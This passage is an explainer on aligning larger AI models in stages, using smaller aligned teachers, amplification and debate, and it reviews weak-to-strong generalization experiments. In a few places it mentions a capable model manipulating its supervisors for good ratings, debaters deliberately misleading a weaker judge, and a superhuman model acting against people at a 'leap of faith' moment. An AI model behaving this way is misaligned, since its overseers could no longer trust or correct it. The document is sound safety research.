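# Aligning larger AI models in stages with smaller aligned teachers

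## The idea of aligning models one size at a time

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Most current methods depend at some point on a person judging whether a system's outputs are good, and they work as long as the person can judge this correctly. Aligning models one size at a time is a proposal for systems whose outputs people can't judge. People align a small model whose outputs they can check. That model supplies the training signal for a slightly larger one, which does the same for the next, and so on up to a model that no person could have supervised directly. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

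### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text only to predict what comes next. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and his dates in office and stopped. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that base models also reproduce whatever patterns their training text contains, including misinformation and abuse.

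Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the objective is still to predict the next piece of text, but every example is a question followed by a good answer, so the model learns to answer questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare several answers to the same question and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like it. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a model can over-optimise it.

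Developers now supplement RLHF in this later training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which a program can grade instead of a person. This doesn't help with questions that no program can grade, which include most questions about whether an answer is honest or a plan is safe.

### Where human judgement runs out

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. To rate this work, a person would have to judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant's answers about it are honest, and whether it is safe to run. Nobody could do that reliably. Because RLHF trains the reward model on human ratings, the reward model would learn from the person's guesses.

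Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind that work, made a similar point in an interview with Daniel Filan (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He argued that RLHF assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing, and that they will miss important bugs if it does the work of millions of people at once. The newsletter *AISN 14* (2023) raises a possibly worse problem, which is that a very capable system could manipulate its supervisors into giving it good ratings, and the training would then reinforce the manipulation.

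### The procedure

Call the models M1, M2, M3 and so on up to Mn, in order of size.

1. People align M1 with ordinary methods. It is small enough that they can check its work.
2. M1 judges a set of examples. A judgement may be a label, a choice between two answers or a score. Developers train M2, a larger base model, on these judgements.
3. M2 takes over as the judge, and its judgements train M3.
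4. The process repeats until it reaches Mn.

In each transfer, the smaller model is the teacher and the larger one is the student. A single transfer is called a step, and a chain is a sequence of steps in which each student becomes the next teacher. The obvious alternative is direct transfer, in which M1 trains Mn without intermediate models. A chain is worth the extra steps only if it works better than direct transfer.

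*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an experiment with a small chain of models. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), labels texts to train Llama-3.2-3B. The 3B model then labels texts to train Llama-3.1-8B, which is not trained on the first model's labels. The task is text classification, so the chain passes on a skill.

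Researchers use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a student model outperforms the teacher that supplied its training signal. The argument for why this could happen is that a large base model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its first training, so the teacher only has to indicate which part of it to use. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) that a model that can write complicated code should in some sense already be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. They hope the student will learn what the teacher intended without copying its mistakes.

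Several small steps may work better than one large one because a teacher should judge a slightly more capable student better than a vastly more capable one. But Mn is n−1 handovers away from the people who aligned M1, and a mistake introduced at M2 can spread to every larger model. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### Where the idea comes from

Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping a long-standing idea and cite four texts for it. The two oldest are by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who first published them in 2014 and 2016. They later appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 and 2019.

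Christiano's earlier text starts from a system that acts as its overseer would approve, which works best if the overseer is very smart. To get such an overseer, he proposes starting with a weak agent, which can oversee a slightly smarter agent if it has a long time to think. That agent can then oversee the next, and so on until the limit is technology rather than the overseer. In his example, a person named Hugh rates the actions of an assistant named Arthur, and consults Arthur while doing so. As Arthur improves, the two of them together become a better overseer. The later text limits the size of each step by requiring that no system be better than what its predecessor can manage with extra time and many copies of itself. This idea grew into iterated amplification.

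Hugh, the human in Christiano's loop, stays involved throughout, whereas in the chain of model sizes people align only M1 unless somebody adds checks along the way. The later proposal therefore needs less human work than Christiano's but requires more trust in the models.

In *Bootstrapped Alignment* (2021), Worley argues that any attempt to align an AI by optimising for alignment fails under enough optimisation pressure, because of Goodhart effects (a measure stops being a good measure once something optimises hard for it). That leaves three options. Not building AI is unrealistic, and nobody knows how to build an AI that stays aligned without relying on optimisation. The third option is to build an AI that is aligned well enough, without pushing the optimisation to a dangerous level, and use it to build a properly aligned one. The proposal is not about model sizes. Worley doubts that the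 idea is original, admits to disliking it, and worries that developers might overshoot the safe level of capability without noticing. If the argument is right, adding steps to a chain of trained models never turns good-enough alignment into proper alignment, because every step is more optimisation.

The best-known version is OpenAI's superalignment plan, which Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then use large amounts of compute to "iteratively align superintelligence". OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured to date, and the team gave itself four years. To align the first automated researcher, they planned to develop a scalable training method, search for problematic behaviour and internals, and test the whole pipeline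 on deliberately misaligned models. In Filan's interview, Leike said the automated researcher would then work out how to align the next iteration of itself, which would work on the problem with more brain power, and so "you kind of bootstrap your way up".

The superalignment plan differs from the chain of model sizes in what the earlier system contributes. In the plan it does research, which might produce a training method that uses none of its own labels, whereas in the chain its judgements are the training data. Burns and colleagues present their own work as one candidate technique, alongside RLHF and others, for aligning the plan's first automated researcher, with bootstrapping to far more capable systems as a later stage. They say such a plan assumes that base models are not already deceptive and that somewhat superhuman models will be around long enough to finish the research before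 much stronger ones arrive.

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* describes the research version as a central feature of both Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's current plans, but doubts that companies will actually spend the resources on it when the time comes. Dickens (2025), in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, objects to the plan itself, arguing that companies that adopt it concede they cannot solve the problem, then rely entirely on a technique nobody has ever used for a problem of unknown difficulty. The objection seems fair against handing the research over to a future system. It has less force against aligning a chain of models one size at a time, at least for now, because anyone with a few models of different sizes can try this and measure the results.

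### Three methods it resembles

In ordinary distillation, a large teacher trains a small student, usually to get a cheaper model with similar abilities, and the ideal student matches its teacher. In staged alignment that would be a failure, because a larger student that reproduced every judgement of a weaker teacher would have gained nothing from its size. Burns and colleagues mention two earlier studies, from 2018 and 2020, in which the student was at least as capable as the teacher, but those students started from random parameters and had access to correct answers.

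A curriculum trains one model on data ordered from easy to hard, and the answers it learns from can be correct at every stage. A chain trains a different model at each stage, and each model above M1 learns from answers that are only as good as its teacher.

A model can also retrain on its own outputs. This may make it more consistent, but it adds no new store of knowledge because no larger base model is involved. The term "bootstrapping" is confusing here because researchers studying noisy labels have long used it for methods in which a model's own predictions help correct its training labels.

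### The three-model experiment

Nobody can yet test whether people can supervise a model far more capable than they are at everything that matters. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. For each task, they trained three models.

- The teacher is a small base model, fine-tuned on correct answers. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes.
- The student is a large base model, fine-tuned on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
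- The ceiling model is the same large base model, fine-tuned on correct answers. Its score, the ceiling, stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned a factor of ten million in training compute. The tasks were of three kinds. The first was 22 public language datasets, on subjects from ethics to sentiment, converted to two-way classification. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best first move. The third was predicting which of two answers people preferred, using ChatGPT's reward-modelling data. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, though by much less in reward modelling. Chains of intermediate models gave a clear benefit only in chess.

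The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in the analogy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors. The students' training text also contained many human-level answers to similar tasks, which may have made their knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down. The first problem is most serious when people supervise a model directly. From M2 upwards, the teachers in a chain are smaller models, so the experiment matches those steps more closely.

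### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − teacher score) / (ceiling − teacher score)

A PGR of 0 means the student scored the same as its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative value. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student gained 15 of the 20 points available, so its PGR is 0.75.

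The PGR does not show the size of the gap. A teacher at 78%, a student at 79.5% and a ceiling of 80% also give 0.75, though the student gains only 1.5 points. With a gap this small, an error of one point in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5. In a chain, the PGR also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose M1 scores 60%, M2 scores 66%, M3 scores 75%, and M3's ceiling is 80%. The PGR is 0.75 measured from M1, but 9/14, or about 0.64, for the last step alone. Only the figure measured from M1 allows a fair comparison with direct transfer.

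Calculating PGR also requires the ceiling, which can't be measured without correct answers. Nobody has those answers in the situation the proposal is meant for, so developers running a real chain could not calculate PGR on the judgements they care about most.

Above all, PGR is calculated from scores on a task, and "aligned" in the proposal means more than scoring well. OpenAI's goal was systems that follow human intent, which depends on how a system behaves across situations, including ones that no test covers. Even the ethics datasets only test whether a model sorts examples the way their labels do. A model might sort honest answers from dishonest ones at the ceiling and still give dishonest ones. The reward-modelling task comes nearest to alignment as developers practise it, but Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. Their figures measure how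 well a student recognises the answers people prefer, but not how an assistant trained on that student's scores would behave.

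## Preparing the teacher

Developers have to decide how large the first teacher, M1, should be, and they can also give it help with its judging.

### How capable the first teacher should be

M1 has to judge the kind of example that M2 will learn from, and a better judge generally produces a better student. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, measured this in image recognition. They trained the classifier of a small image model for different lengths of time to get teachers ranging from poor to fairly good. Each taught the same student, whose ceiling was 74% accuracy. PGR was high for the teachers closest to that ceiling and fell steadily as the teachers got worse.

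*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for language models on SciQ, a set of science exam questions where the model decides whether a given answer is right. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 66.1% as a teacher, and the largest GPT-2 model reached 68.2% after training on its labels. With the next size up as the teacher, which scored 3.3 points higher (69.4%), the same student scored 4.8 points higher (73.0%).

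This favours a larger M1. The argument for a smaller one is that people have to check it. A very small model is easy to test on thousands of questions, and people can answer most of the questions it can handle. But its representation of what it is judging may be crude. It might catch a plain falsehood but miss an answer that misleads by leaving something out, and checking won't fix that. A larger model is more likely to catch both, but it will also make more judgements that people can't verify. The experiments measure how much a stronger teacher helps its student, but not how much harder it is to check. The sensible choice is probably the largest model whose judgements people can still verify on the questions it will teach, though we can only guess how large that is.

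Developers can try to avoid the choice by keeping M1 small and bringing in ability from elsewhere, but M1 still has to be above a minimum size. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, rejected GPT-2 models as teachers because they weren't capable enough to work with a stronger model, and used a model with 7 billion parameters instead.

### Iterated amplification

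One way to make the teacher more capable is to use several copies of the same model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds the teacher from a person, H, and several copies of the current model, X. H splits a hard question into parts, the copies answer the parts, and H combines their answers. X learns to imitate this team, which is called Amplify(X).

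One test task shows how a cycle works. A fixed rule sends each of 64 items to an item in the same set, and the question is where a given item ends up after k applications of the rule. Suppose X can already answer for k = 6, and the question has k = 12.

1. H asks one copy of X where the item ends up after 6 applications.
2. H takes that answer and asks another copy where it ends up after 6 more.
3. H combines the parts, which here just means passing on the second answer. Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification.
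4. Training adjusts X to give this answer to the original question directly, without any subquestions. This is the distillation.
5. X can now answer for 12 applications, so in the next cycle the team can answer for 24.

At first X answers at random, so the team can only do what H can do alone. X learns the team's answers to simple questions, which lets the team answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H's part, and this model produces the training data.

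Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five such tasks, including finding the shortest route through a network. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, whereas amplification required only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H per task. But H was a hand-written program that always split the questions correctly. They say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

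X is also the same network throughout and improves only by training, so the 2018 experiments didn't test a handover to a larger model. In a chain of model sizes, several copies of M1 would work on a question too hard for one of them, and M2 would learn from their combined judgement.

### Debate

A stronger model may have knowledge that M1 and its copies lack. In debate, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, and the teacher reads their arguments before judging. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In a chain, the obvious debaters are copies of M2's base model, so the model being trained influences its own training signal. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might deliberately mislead the teacher, and they rely on the opposing debater to point this out.

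The teachers were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the student and as both debaters. Each debate had three turns. The first debater argued for its side, the second argued against it and listed flaws, and the first replied. Four teachers each read a different debate on every question and learned from the correct answers. They then labelled new questions, again with debates to read, and the student learned from the average of their labels.

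| Dataset | Plain teacher | Student of plain teacher | Student of four debate-reading teachers | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CosmosQA (common-sense reading) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
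| AnthropicHH (which answer people prefer) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The PGR figures look better than the underlying scores because the teacher is only 2 to 4 points below the ceiling. Of the four rows, AnthropicHH is the most closely related to values, but we can learn almost nothing from it. All its scores, including that of the model trained on correct answers, are within 1.2 points of 50%, which is about what guessing between two options would give.

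Much of the improvement also depended on having four teachers that read different debates. A single debate-reading teacher raised PGR on SciQ only from 0.44 to 0.50. Four teachers that all read the same debate reached 0.53, and four that read different debates reached 0.76. Lang and colleagues didn't compare these setups with four teachers that read no debate, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to debate.

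Sang and colleagues found that debate made a smaller teacher worse. Their teacher was a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the debaters and the student were 7-billion-parameter base models. The teacher scored 67.6% on SciQ without help, 64.2% after one round of debate and 66.7% after three, and the student's score fell slightly, from 82.6% to 82.2%. In one case, the teacher correctly answered no when asked directly whether organic chemistry is the study of hydrogen, but answered yes after reading an argument for each side. Sang and colleagues suggest that the transcripts were too long for such a small model and that debate may not suit questions with definite answers. Lang and colleagues' gain on the same dataset is evidence against the second explanation.

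A simpler kind of help worked better for this teacher. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote some background facts on each question, which raised the teacher's accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9% and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. The drawback is that nobody argues the other side, so the teacher has to trust the facts.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that separates debate's successes from its failures. In their version, one model proposes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. They compared this with the same setup without the critic. On code and logic puzzles, the critic improved the judge's score (which counts right and wrong answers equally) by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no real difference in the other two.

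The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the failed pairings. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In the successful pairings, the main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong answers. This matters for a teacher because approving a wrong answer trains the student to produce more like it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as noted by Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train any students on the judgements. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026, describes the condition for a critic to help as a minimum capability for the judge. That is hard to reconcile with their paper, where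 the judge's raw capability did not predict which pairings would benefit.

Longer debates rarely help. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' tests, and Lang and colleagues' results got worse after three turns because the debaters lost track. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra turn didn't help the normal judge, but did help one that the researchers had weakened by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words.

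In debate's best-known result, from Khan and colleagues (2024), debate raised the accuracy of non-expert models from 48% to 76% and of people from 60% to 88%. These judges couldn't see the text that the questions were about, so debaters could help simply by quoting it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and Elasky and colleagues describe the gains as smaller or absent where the judge could see everything. A teacher in a chain will usually see the whole example, so the smaller gains are the better guide to how much debate would help it.

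### Ensembles and specialised teachers

An ensemble combines the judgements of several teachers, in the hope that the teachers make different mistakes. In bagging, each teacher learns from a different random sample of the same data, and the teachers then vote or average their answers. Sang and colleagues combined 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 and raised the teacher's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. Among the students, the second-smallest GPT-2 gained 1.9 points, the third size gained 1.2, and the largest gained nothing. The researchers suspect that the gap between teacher and student was too wide.

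Boosting trains the teachers one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier teachers got wrong. The better of two boosting methods raised the teacher's score from 68.5% to 69.5%, but the largest student's score fell from 68.5% to 67.9%. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also trains its weak models iteratively, then combines them token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as they write an answer. The paper reports significant improvements in the student, including on data unlike the student's training data.

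Liu and Alahi gave each teacher a subject. They divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, among up to eight teachers, so that each of the eight covered 125. The difficulty is deciding which teacher should label a picture when nobody knows what is in it. Their method uses the student's own guess:

1. A general teacher trains the student first.
2. The student predicts a label for each picture.
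3. The specialist whose answer is closest to that prediction labels the picture.
4. The method discards labels where teacher and student disagree too much, and the student trains on the rest.
5. The process repeats with more, narrower specialists.

With a perfect choice of specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the teachers' combined accuracy by more than 5 points, and the method achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and the discarding step, PGR was more than 15% higher than with one teacher. On a second image dataset, six specialists gave gains of 14% and 17%, depending on the form of the labels. Liu and Alahi say it is unclear whether these results carry over to language or reward modelling. A further worry with values is that a student that chooses the teacher closest to its own opinion could confirm a view that people wanted to change.

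More accurate teachers don't always produce better students. In one of Sang and colleagues' comparisons, an ensemble with 71.9% accuracy produced a student with 73.1%, while one with 71.4% produced a student with 73.8%. With 2,000 test items, differences this small may be due to chance. But in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student, because a student picks up only the errors it can represent. In their example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The proof covers linear students, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen model, and doesn't extend to fine-tuning a whole language model.

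Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which teacher to trust. Without correct answers, two situations can look identical but call for opposite choices. Choosing a teacher therefore requires some correct answers, though fewer than training would. People can provide these more easily for M1's questions than for those of any later teacher, so the start of the chain is the best place to compare candidates.

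### Leike's combinations

Amplification and debate are forms of scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Jan Leike's post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) lists eight ways to combine such methods with weak-to-strong training. The teachers in his post are people, but in a chain M1 could take their place. The last column applies in both cases.

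| Combination | How it works | What the teacher must do |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted preferences | People compare answers with AI help. The strongest model learns from these comparisons to act as a reward model, which trains other models. | Use the help without being misled by it |
| Debate | People judge some debates, and the strongest model generalizes their verdicts to new ones. | Pick the better argument in a sample of cases |
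| Splitting tasks | Models split tasks until they can't go further. A reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods supervises the smallest parts. | Judge small parts only |
| Weak-to-strong first | A strong model learns from human examples or ratings, then assists in oversight. | Give examples or ratings without help |
| Oversight first | People train a model with scalable oversight, then apply weak-to-strong training to it. | Judge well with help from the start |
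| Division of labour | Oversight covers the tasks people can supervise, and generalization covers the others. | Know which tasks it can judge |
| Weak-to-strong as a check | People train a model with oversight. A reward model trained on human labels then evaluates it. | Give labels good enough to expose faults |
| Oversight as a check | A weak-to-strong reward model trains the main model. People then look for faults, with that model as their assistant. | Find faults with help from the model it is checking |

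Several of these depend on training other models against a strong reward model that learned from weaker judgements, the step Burns and colleagues left out.

### How good a judge the teacher has to be

Amplification aims to make the teacher a team that is at least as good at judging as the student is at acting, and the student only has to imitate that team. In the plain chain, the teacher may be a worse judge than the student, and the student has to generalize past the teacher's mistakes.

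Leike calls relying on the second a "leap of faith" and says he is not a fan of it. It may work well wherever people can test it, but it is meant for use where they can't. He expects a superhuman model to know when people are taking the leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to act against them. A good enough judge would make the leap unnecessary, but the reply in favor of the plain chain is that such a judge may not be available. Sang and colleagues call the assumption behind scalable oversight overly optimistic, because keeping assisted people ahead of models gets harder as the models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

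In amplification, the overseer improves along with the system it oversees, as in Christiano's example of Hugh and Arthur. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The aided language-model teachers didn't stay ahead of their students. Sang and colleagues' best teacher combined eleven runs with background facts and scored 76.8%, while its student scored 85.1%. That teacher had improved by 9.2 points and the student by only 2.5, so this was still a plain chain with a better teacher.

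A more basic objection to amplification is that some problems can't be usefully divided, because the difficulty lies in seeing how everything fits together. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole, but reply that X still has something to learn if ten copies do 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another if the task requires it, and X may learn to treat the problem as a whole even though the copies divided it. Their example is a choice between two designs for a transit system, which they divide into cost, usefulness and risks, and then into smaller questions such as typical delays. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals. These points make it plausible that division helps with planning and evaluation. It is less plausible for problems that depend on a single new idea,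 and the toy tasks can't show whether division helps there because they all divide neatly.

Errors may also build up, since a combined answer depends on several others being right. The experiments show a small effect of this kind, with the team slightly less accurate at one level of difficulty than X was at the level below. As a partial safeguard, the program playing H returned a question mark when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent. This would not catch a mistake that all the copies make.

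The most important objection for alignment concerns the combining step, which can require value judgements, such as how much cost a faster route justifies. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such judgements along with the skill. But the model that imitates H produces the training data, so X learns H's values only as well as that model has learned them. The toy tasks don't test this because they involve no value judgements.

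Leike expects to need both approaches. His rough target is a model trained with up to 10,000 times the compute of a human-level one. He guesses that plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and that another 10 to 100 could come from work being easier to judge than to do. Scalable oversight or other methods would have to supply the remaining 10 to 100. Only the second estimate is supported by a measurement. In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, the gap between the answers raters could evaluate and those they could write corresponded to a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 in training compute.

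## Training the student on the teacher's labels

In the simplest kind of step, the teacher labels a set of examples and developers fine-tune the student on those labels. The labels don't change once training starts, and the student isn't trained on any ground-truth labels.

Burns and colleagues split each of their language datasets in half, then trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other for the student. The labels were probabilities, so the student also learned how confident the teacher was. A label of 0.9, for example, means that the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 90%. In chess, the label was the move the teacher rated most probable, and the teacher and student each had a separate set of 50,000 puzzles. In reward modelling, the label was the teacher's estimate of the probability that people would prefer one answer to another. Training took two passes over the data for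 language tasks, five for chess and one for reward modelling.

### Results of single steps in 2023

Burns and colleagues found that PGR on the 22 language tasks was above 20% even when a very small model taught a very large one. It rose with teacher size and with student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

Results on chess were less encouraging. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers, and for any given teacher it fell as the student grew. The base models had seen many chess games in their first training and could already solve a good share of the puzzles, and training on a much weaker teacher's labels made some large students worse than they were without fine-tuning. Chess is also the task where a chain of smaller steps later helped.

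In reward modelling, PGR was roughly 10%, and it almost never exceeded 20%, even when teacher and student were close in size. This was the worst result of the three tasks, and reward modelling is the one closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues list the difference from the language tasks as an open question. Training the student first on the text of the conversations and answers, without the human preferences, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. But some of those answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up information that a student in practice wouldn't have.

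The gains on language tasks may partly reflect how easy it was to bring out what the largest models knew. On seven of these tasks, Burns and colleagues put five teacher-labelled examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. For the largest students, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, and sometimes better.

### Learning the teacher's errors

Fine-tuning adjusts the student to match the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would perform no better than the teacher, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. The student can therefore outperform the teacher only if it doesn't match all of the teacher's labels.

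Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy against the correct answers often rose at first, then started dropping well before the end of a single pass over the data. The student was learning the pattern of the teacher's mistakes. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen many times, because here every example was new. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

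Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling. On language tasks, it would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels was highest. Finding the peak requires correct answers, so Burns and colleagues call this method cheating and use it only to measure how much the errors reduce performance.

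Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions in much simpler models. In simulations, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varied how well the student's initial training matched the task. A well-prepared student quickly passed its teacher, but its error then levelled off at a limit that depended on the noise in the teacher's labels. A poorly prepared student still had not passed its teacher after 2,000 training steps. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines how the number of labels affects the student in simple regression models. Under some conditions, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels lies between a lower and an upper limit. Under others, more labels help as long as the student is large enough. Neither result shows where the limits are for a language model, but both are reasons not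 to assume that more labels or longer training will help.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer on test examples. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10 percentage points of that agreement must be on examples the teacher got wrong. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students were copying the teacher's errors.

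Agreement with the teacher's errors fell steadily as students grew, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones when data is limited. Disagreeing with the teacher helps only where the teacher is wrong, so lower agreement doesn't guarantee a better student. In chess, overall agreement also fell with student size, but performance gap recovered (PGR) got worse.

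Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a student on its teacher's flawed labels made correct answers easier to recover from the student's internal activations. They measured this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read those activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the base model and 78% on the model fine-tuned on the teacher's labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. The outputs of the model fine-tuned on the teacher's labels were less accurate than the probe.

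### The auxiliary confidence loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In ordinary fine-tuning, it measures only how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues added a second part that pulls the student towards its own prediction:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t)

For a yes-or-no question, the terms are:

- f is the student's probability for "yes".
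- f_w is the teacher's probability for "yes", which is the label.
- f̂_t is the student's own prediction turned into a definite answer. It is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. For a prediction p and a target q, it is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].
- α is the weight on the student's own answer. It starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

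The threshold t moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes". This matches the datasets, which have equal numbers of both answers, and discourages the student from giving every example the same answer.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on a question and the teacher gives it 0.3, while t is 0.5 and α has reached 0.75. The student's prediction counts as a definite "yes", so f̂_t is 1.

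- Compared with the teacher's label, the cross-entropy is −[0.3 ln 0.8 + 0.7 ln 0.2], or about 1.19.
- Compared with the student's own answer, it is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.
- The total loss is 0.25 × 1.19 + 0.75 × 0.22, or about 0.47.

The same loss can be written with a single target that is a weighted average of the two answers, which makes its effect easier to see. Here the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student from 0.8 down towards 0.3, so it would end up agreeing with the teacher. The confidence loss instead moves it slightly up, towards 0.825. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.65, so the student would become less sure but still answer "yes".

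With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student came close to the ceiling. The students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 without the confidence loss.

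The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was not much larger than the teacher, which is the situation a chain of small steps is meant to create. It also failed on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct answers. Moving the threshold is only practical when there are few possible answers, so the method doesn't apply directly to free text.

The calculation above is the same whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", so if the student is confident and wrong, the loss makes it more confident. Reinforcing the student's confident answers is often reasonable on science questions, because a large base model probably knows more than a small teacher. In training on values, the teacher's purpose may be to change what the base model would say, and a loss that reinforces the student's first answer could work against that. The reported gains come from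 classification tasks, so they don't settle whether the loss would do this.

Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to stop the student from copying errors. Stronger regularization (limits on how far or how freely training can change a model), loss functions designed for noisy labels, and training on rephrased questions brought no clear improvement. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels on which the teacher was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. They didn't tune these methods fully, so some may work better than these results suggest.

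### EleutherAI's tests

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model about one-sixteenth the size, using 25 language datasets. Four datasets were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. On the other 21, the student always beat its teacher, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

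The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135, or 0.079 with a rank-based test). EleutherAI points out that the gap between its two models corresponds to a range where Burns and colleagues had also found little effect, so the two results are compatible. The evidence that the confidence loss helps at very large gaps still comes from OpenAI's own experiment.

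Nothing else that EleutherAI tried helped consistently:

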